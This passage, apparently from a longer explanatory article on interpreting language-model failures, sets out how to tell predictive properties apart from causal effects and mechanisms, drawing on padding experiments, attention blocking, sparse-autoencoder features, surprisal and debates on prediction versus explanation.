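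None of these comparisons tests whether the ranking changes when the predictor is retrained on new samples of inputs. Stable accuracy doesn't show that the ranking is stable. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, removing the 30 highest-ranked phrases barely changed the AUROC, so predictors with very different rankings could be about equally accurate.

Al-Haque and Johnson's top property is probably the most likely to keep a high rank, because its SHAP value is far above that of the fourth property. Below tenth place, the SHAP values cluster near zero, so small errors could reorder many of those properties. The study has far fewer repositories than tasks, and for properties that describe a repository, the number of repositories matters more. Randomly splitting the repositories in half and training a predictor on each half would give a first estimate of how far down the list the order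 holds.

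## Does a property that predicts failure explain it?

A property can predict failure in every new sample without playing any part in causing it. In the earlier table of 200 prompts, length predicted failure only because long prompts usually needed more steps, and another 200 prompts of the same kind would show the same pattern. So even a stable ranking doesn't settle whether shortening a prompt would help, or what goes wrong inside the model. These are separate claims that need different evidence:

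| Claim | Evidence needed | Example for prompt length |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction: failure is more common when the property is high | Accurate predictions on held-out cases | Longer prompts fail more often in new data |
| Effect: changing the property changes the failure rate | Edited inputs that differ only in that property | The same problem fails more often after padding |
| Mechanism: a particular internal computation produces the failure | Intervention on the target model's activations or weights | Correcting how the model handles distant text removes the extra failures |

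A random forest's importance scores measure only how much each property helps it predict failure. They can't establish or rule out that changing the property would change the failure rate. For example, if every prompt in the data is 2,000 words long, length can't predict which ones fail, even if cutting them all to 200 words would halve the failure rate.

### Changing length and steps separately

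To find out whether length has an effect, researchers can edit prompts and leave everything else alone. Suppose they start with 100 short problems and write three more versions of each. One version has irrelevant text added, one needs more reasoning steps in the same number of words, and one has both changes. The possible results point to different conclusions:

| What raises the failure rate | Conclusion |
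|---|---|
| Padding, but not extra steps | Length has an effect, and steps ranked high only because long prompts have more of them |
| Extra steps, but not padding | Length was a stand-in for steps, so shortening prompts won't help |
| Either change alone | Both have effects, and the four versions show how large each one is |
| Only the two changes together | Length matters only when the problem also needs many steps, or the reverse |
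| Neither change | Something else that accompanies length is responsible, or the edits were too small |

Using the same problems in every version keeps topic and vocabulary almost constant. Suppose that, out of 100 problems, 18 fail only when padded and 6 fail only when unpadded, so padding raises the failure rate by 12 percentage points. Language models answer partly at random, so some results would change without any edit, but those changes should be equally common in both directions. If padding had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would happen only about 2% of the time.

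Varying two correlated properties separately can change how much each appears to matter. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested models on chains of logical deduction. In the original data, each context contained only the statements that the proof needed, so context length rose with proof depth (correlation 0.97). A regression for four models gave context length a coefficient of −1.48 and proof depth a coefficient of −0.15, which was too small to distinguish from zero (P = 0.108). The researchers then removed the correlation by asking questions of different depths about the same context. The coefficients became −0.54 for length and −0.36 for depth, both clearly below zero.

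Someone who trusted the original regression would have shortened the contexts and ignored the depth of the proofs. But the remaining effect of length isn't purely an effect of padding, because a shallow question about a long context leaves most of the statements unused, and these could distract the model.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of an extra step. Models had to give a person's birth year. In the easier task, the prompt states the year directly, while in the harder one, the model must follow a link before it can retrieve the year. Without background text, the harder input is only seven sentences, or about 100 tokens. Even so, every configuration except the 8-billion-parameter Transformers (the standard architecture for language models) scored within five percentage points of the 33.3% expected from guessing. Because the input is so short, its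 length is unlikely to be the cause. But these were research models, and the result doesn't show that one extra step would make a large commercial model fail.

An experiment can also vary the number of steps without isolating its effect. In *CRiT-QA* (2026), two-step questions come with two misleading chains of paragraphs, and four-step questions come with four. Gemini-2.5-Pro gave exactly the right answer to 44.9% of two-step questions, 45.1% of three-step questions and 40.7% of four-step questions. The designers wanted difficulty to rise in this way, which is reasonable for a benchmark, but the drop at four steps could come from the extra step, the extra misleading paragraphs or the extra text.

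### What padding changes besides length

Padding can have side effects, because ordinary text can distract a model and text placed between the facts and the question moves them apart. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to remove these side effects one at a time. They inserted up to about 30,000 tokens between the facts and the question in four kinds of short problem. They mainly tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct (version 0.3).

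The first experiment padded the inputs with essays and tested whether the models could still find the facts. Llama recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word from inputs of about 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than without the padding. The second experiment replaced the essays with blank spaces, which should distract a model very little, but accuracy still fell on every task. With 30,000 spaces, Llama's accuracy fell by 7% on grade-school maths and 48% on a task that required adding three of 50 listed numbers. The third experiment put the spaces before both the facts and the question, so that the two stayed together. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral.

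This is good evidence that length affects these two models, but the effect varies. With 30,000 spaces added, GPT-4o's score on the maths problems fell by 7.0 points, while Gemini 2.0's rose by 6.2. The experiment also added thousands of tokens, far more than the differences in length in most failure tables, so it can't explain why a 180-word prompt fails more often than a 45-word one.

Du and colleagues also tested a remedy, and the results give further support. They had the model copy out the relevant text, then solve the problem from a new prompt that contained only the copy. With 26,250 tokens of essay padding, this raised Mistral's accuracy on the maths problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. Part of the gain must come from the copying itself, because accuracy without padding also rose, from 70.6% to 76.2%. But the gain was much larger with padding, as expected if length was reducing accuracy.

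Length could also cause failures by changing what the model does during the run. *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a study of how added context shortens a model's reasoning, puts 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays before an unchanged problem. If a model fails because it reasons less after a long input, making it reason for as long as it does on the problem alone should remove the extra failures. If they remain, length must also cause failures in some other way.

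### From edited inputs to internal computation

Du and colleagues' last experiment changed the model's computation. Language models draw on earlier tokens through a process called *attention*, and the researchers blocked attention to all the padding. Llama and Mistral could then use only the facts and the question, as in the short prompt, but the positions of the two were still up to 30,000 tokens apart. Accuracy fell anyway:

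| Task | Llama, no padding | Llama, 30,000 blocked tokens | Mistral, no padding | Mistral, 30,000 blocked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three listed numbers | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| Grade-school maths | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

Distraction can't cause these failures, because the padding could not influence the answer. The only remaining difference is position, which suggests that the models handle large distances badly. Du and colleagues connect this with earlier work that traced such problems to the positions models were trained on.

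The experiment narrows down the mechanism, but to identify it, researchers would still need to find which parts of the model respond badly to distance, correct the position signal there and see whether accuracy recovers. Blocking attention also puts the model in an unfamiliar state, much as shuffling a column creates unfamiliar prompts. Llama's accuracy on the programming task fell by 50 points with blocked tokens but by only 19.4 with spaces, so some of the damage from blocking may not occur with ordinary long prompts.

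*Beyond the Opening* (2026) combines the same two kinds of test for a run property, the first token of a model's written reasoning. Replacing that token with one associated with shorter reasoning shortened the reasoning. The first token still affected the remaining length when the researchers held the text after it fixed. Blocking later tokens' attention to the first one reduced the difference in length, so at least part of the influence passes directly through attention. The study measured reasoning length, not failure, but a study of failures could use the same sequence of tests.

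### When an internal signal only reflects a word

Measuring activations without changing them can be just as correlational as counting words. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) gives an example using GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. The task was *indirect object identification*. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". It got 61 of 300 such prompts wrong.

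Moghadasi and Ghaderi looked for internal signs of failure using a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that represents a model's activations as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. They compared all 24,576 features between failures and successes. The feature with the largest difference, automatically labeled "cryptographic keys", was active in 42 of the 61 failures and 3 of the 239 successes.

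The feature was almost inactive except on the 45 prompts where the object was "the keys". The model failed 42 of those prompts (93.3%) and only 19 of the other 255 (7.5%), so the feature may predict failure simply because it identifies those prompts. Its link to failure doesn't show that GPT-2 confuses door keys with encryption keys and loses track of who received them, though it might suggest this.

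The feature predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.839. A yes-or-no column for whether the prompt contains "the keys" would do about as well. It would be "yes" for 42 of 61 failures (68.9%) and 3 of 239 successes (1.3%), which gives an AUROC of (1 + 0.689 − 0.013)/2, or about 0.838. The feature therefore added almost nothing beyond the presence of that phrase. A logistic regression on all 768 raw activations reached 0.929, so the activations did contain information about other failures. But predicting those failures doesn't explain them. A model computes its activations from the prompt, so they can reflect almost any input property that goes with failure, whether or not that property contributes to it.

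Moghadasi and Ghaderi then tested whether the feature caused the failures. They subtracted its contribution from the activations at every token and reran the 45 prompts. Accuracy should have risen if the feature was the cause, but it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two. The feature alone, at that layer, did not keep GPT-2 from answering correctly. The cause could still lie in an earlier layer or in several features acting together, which this test would not detect.

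The feature ranking was also unstable. When the researchers generated new prompts with other random seeds, the same feature came first in only one of five runs, but the failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75.0% and 93.3% in all five. The input property was therefore a more reliable finding than the internal feature, although the feature might look more like an explanation.

There is fairly good evidence that the phrase "the keys" has an effect. The program that wrote the prompts chose the object, names and place at random, so prompts with "the keys" should not differ systematically from the rest in other ways. It is unclear why the phrase matters. Moghadasi and Ghaderi recommend excluding words with a second common meaning, but "ball" also has more than one meaning, and none of the other seven objects had a failure rate above 16.2%.

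A stronger test of the mechanism would use pairs of prompts that are identical except that one has "the keys" and the other has "a book". Researchers could copy activations from the successful run into the failing one, one layer at a time, and record which layers restore the right name. They would also need to copy activations from unrelated prompts, to check that the recovery depends on what they copied and not just on disturbing the model.

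Work on arithmetic comes closer to connecting a visible pattern of errors with a mechanism. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that the models they studied do simple sums using rules of thumb, each carried out by particular neurons. For instance, a neuron might respond when one of the numbers falls within a certain range and make matching answers more likely. When the researchers disabled the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell more on sums that fitted the rule than on others. A forest given the numbers in each sum could detect such a pattern, and the experiment shows how it can arise. But the researchers induced these errors. To explain the models' ordinary mistakes, they would have to show that the relevant rules are missing or too weak, and that strengthening them produces the right answers.

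### Surprisal as intermediate evidence

Some measurements, such as *surprisal*, fall between a property of the text and a reading of the model's internal state. Surprisal measures how unexpected a token is to a language model, given the text before it. It is −log₂ P, where P is the probability the model gave the token, so a token with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. A sentence's surprisal, unlike its length, differs between models. But calculating it takes only the model's probabilities for the prompt, not its activations or its answer.

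In *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025) used logistic regression and a small neural network to predict, from surprisal and related measures, when a model would misjudge whether an expression was figurative or literal. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a set of idioms, the neural network had an F1 score of zero when given any one of three simpler measures alone, such as the average log probability of the text. It scored 41.3 out of 100 with the fuller set of measures, and 50.0 with extra measurements around the idiom.

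Mi and colleagues report substantial gains on every data set and for every family of models, but their results are more uneven. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on one set of metaphors, the F1 score was 76.6 with the simpler measures and at most 74.5 with the fuller set. Some of the highest scores are weak evidence about surprisal. On a set of figurative nouns, the same model's F1 was 98.9 with either kind of measure. A rule that always predicts an error would also score 98.9 if the model got about 98% of the sentences wrong.

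Where surprisal predicts errors, it gives a clue about the mechanism that length does not, because it shows that the model assigned the wording a low probability before answering. The unexpected wording might cause the misreading. Or the model might have seen too few examples of an idiom in training, which could cause both the high surprisal and the error. To tell these apart, researchers could reword the sentence around the idiom to make it more predictable without changing its meaning or length, then check whether the model makes fewer errors. Mi and colleagues did not edit the sentences this way.

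### Properties that nobody measured

An importance ranking can include only the properties in the table, so it gives no sign that a useful property was never measured. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) show how much an unmeasured property can matter in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*. They trained a copy of the language model Qwen3.6-27B to write text that would activate a given internal feature of the original model. For 231 of 1,998 features (11.6%), none of the copy's eight attempts activated the feature.

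Their failure analysis used Fisher's exact test, rather than trees, to compare failure rates between groups of features. The test calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. The cases were internal features rather than prompts, but a forest that predicted failures from a table of properties would have the same problem.

An obvious property to measure is the kind of token on which a feature is most active. This turned out to be useless. The failure rate was 10.6% for features that peaked on punctuation, digits or spaces, and 11.7% for the rest (P = 0.61). A different property separated the failures much better. The researchers labelled the features by what their typical texts had in common, without knowing which ones had failed:

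| What the feature responds to | Features | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| A place in a template | 167 | 37.7% |
| A copy of earlier text | 32 | 34.4% |
| Numbers | 55 | 27.3% |
| A place in a list or table | 103 | 25.2% |
| A particular word | 818 | 4.5% |
| A topic | 191 | 1.6% |

A forest trained only on the type of token would have had an AUROC near 0.5, a sign that the table lacked a relevant property. Researchers don't get that sign when the table contains a moderately good substitute for the missing property, as length was for reasoning steps in the 200-prompt table.

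The same study also tried, unsuccessfully, to use a predictor to reduce failures. Features that seldom activate in ordinary text failed far more often, and this rarity predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.846. A plausible explanation was that the model had seen too few examples, so De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained it on texts that activated the features it had missed. This fixed 26 features but broke 304, and the failure rate rose from 11.6% to 25.5%.

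Suitable text was available for the failing features, which had activated a median of 2,760 times in a large sample. Another language model, given 16 example passages for each feature, activated 84.5% of the rarest quarter, compared with 62.4% for the trained model. De Schamphelaere and colleagues conclude that the internal direction doesn't convey the structure in which such a feature is active, such as a template or a list. Their training may also have damaged the model in general and hidden a real benefit, so the experiment can't completely rule out lack of practice as a cause. It does show that a property can predict failures well and still be a poor guide to fixing them.

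### Is accurate prediction a form of explanation?

Some researchers would object that a good predictor already explains a great deal. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* claims to offer "causal explanation and prediction". Its preprint gives the example of a model with levels of (1, 2, 4, 2) on four abilities and a question that demands levels of (0, 4, 1, 0). The model will probably fail, and the explanation is that its second ability is at level 2 when the question requires level 4.

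The published version applies this to DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, which has levels of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. Typical questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, require levels of 2, 1 and 0 in these abilities. The hard questions in a set of olympiad mathematics require levels of about 4 and sometimes 5. The model solved 90.5% of the GSM8K questions and 13.3% of the olympiad questions. The researchers also use the model's profile to argue that reducing its quantitative reasoning to 3 would hardly affect its results on GSM8K, but that reducing it to 1 would affect them greatly.

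The case for calling this an explanation is stronger than it would be for a ranking of word counts, because people can understand what the scales measure, and the same 19 ratings predict failures on benchmarks that weren't used to train the forests. The ratings can also account for results that seem contradictory. For example, the model scored 59.1% on GPQA, a set of science questions, and 61.8% on an easier set of olympiad problems, even though GPQA requires less reasoning. According to the profiles, the reason is GPQA's demand for scientific knowledge.

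Leo Breiman defended prediction more generally in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). He criticised statisticians for assuming a simple model of how nature produces data and then drawing conclusions from the model's coefficients. If the model fits nature badly, those conclusions describe the model rather than nature. He preferred to treat the process as a black box, find the algorithm that best predicts new cases, and extract information from that algorithm. On this view, Al-Haque and Johnson's forest is a better source of information about an agent's failures than their logistic regression, which is easier to read but less accurate.

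Galit Shmueli, in *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010), replied that explaining and predicting are different goals, and that the best model for one may not be the best for the other. The expected squared error of a prediction is

noise + bias² + variance,

where bias is the systematic error from using the wrong form of model and variance is the error from estimating it with limited data. An explanatory model should have as little bias as possible. A predictive model only needs a small total. Suppose that leaving out a property with a real but weak effect adds 0.002 to the squared bias and reduces the variance by 0.005. The predictor becomes more accurate, and its account of the causes becomes worse.

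Shmueli accepts causal explanations tested without experiments, as in the many fields where researchers use observational data and rely on theory to justify the causal interpretation. Few theories of language models are strong enough for this. But researchers can rerun a model on an edited prompt as often as they like, which is impossible with patients or economies. Because this test is so easy to run, they have little reason to infer effects from a ranking alone.

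Explaining a failure by a lack of one of the abilities in *General Scales* is also partly circular. *General Scales* estimates a model's ability from how its success rate changes as the demands increase, so the explanation partly describes the model's record on similar questions. It still makes testable predictions about new questions. But it doesn't identify anything in the model that someone could repair, and nobody has directly set a model's quantitative reasoning to 1 to check the counterfactual.

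To test whether a demand affects the model's success, researchers could rewrite a question so that it requires less logical reasoning while its other ratings stay the same, then check whether the model succeeds as often as the forest predicts. Such edits would be hard to make because the ratings for some demands are highly correlated. Accurate predictions would be evidence that the demands the scales measure affect success as well as predict it, but they would not explain the model's internal computations.

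How much explanation someone needs depends on what they want to do. A company choosing which questions to give a model can rely on demand profiles if they predict well on its kind of questions. An engineer who wants to change the model needs to know which computation to change.

### What rankings do well

A property can be used to sort cases by risk if it predicts failure, even if it doesn't explain it. With GPT-2, a rule that flags every prompt containing "the keys" would flag 45 of the 300 prompts, including 42 of the 61 failures. Someone could send those prompts to another model without knowing why GPT-2 fails on them. Such a rule works as long as new prompts resemble the old ones. A rule based on length, for example, could stop working if users started pasting long documents above simple questions.

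A ranking also makes experiments practical. Testing every combination of 54 yes-or-no properties would be impossible, but testing every combination of the top three takes only eight versions of each prompt. Researchers should still test any other property they have reason to suspect, especially one that hardly varied in the original data.

Some of the hypotheses that a ranking suggests are easier to test than others. The three properties that ranked highest for Al-Haque and Johnson's coding agent describe the required code change, and changing them usually means setting a different task. The fourth, the number of top-level folders in the repository, is easier to change. Researchers could move the folders into a single parent folder, correct the file paths and rerun the agent on the same tasks. If it solved no more of them than before, the number of folders was probably a sign of something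 else about those repositories, such as their size or how their code is organised.
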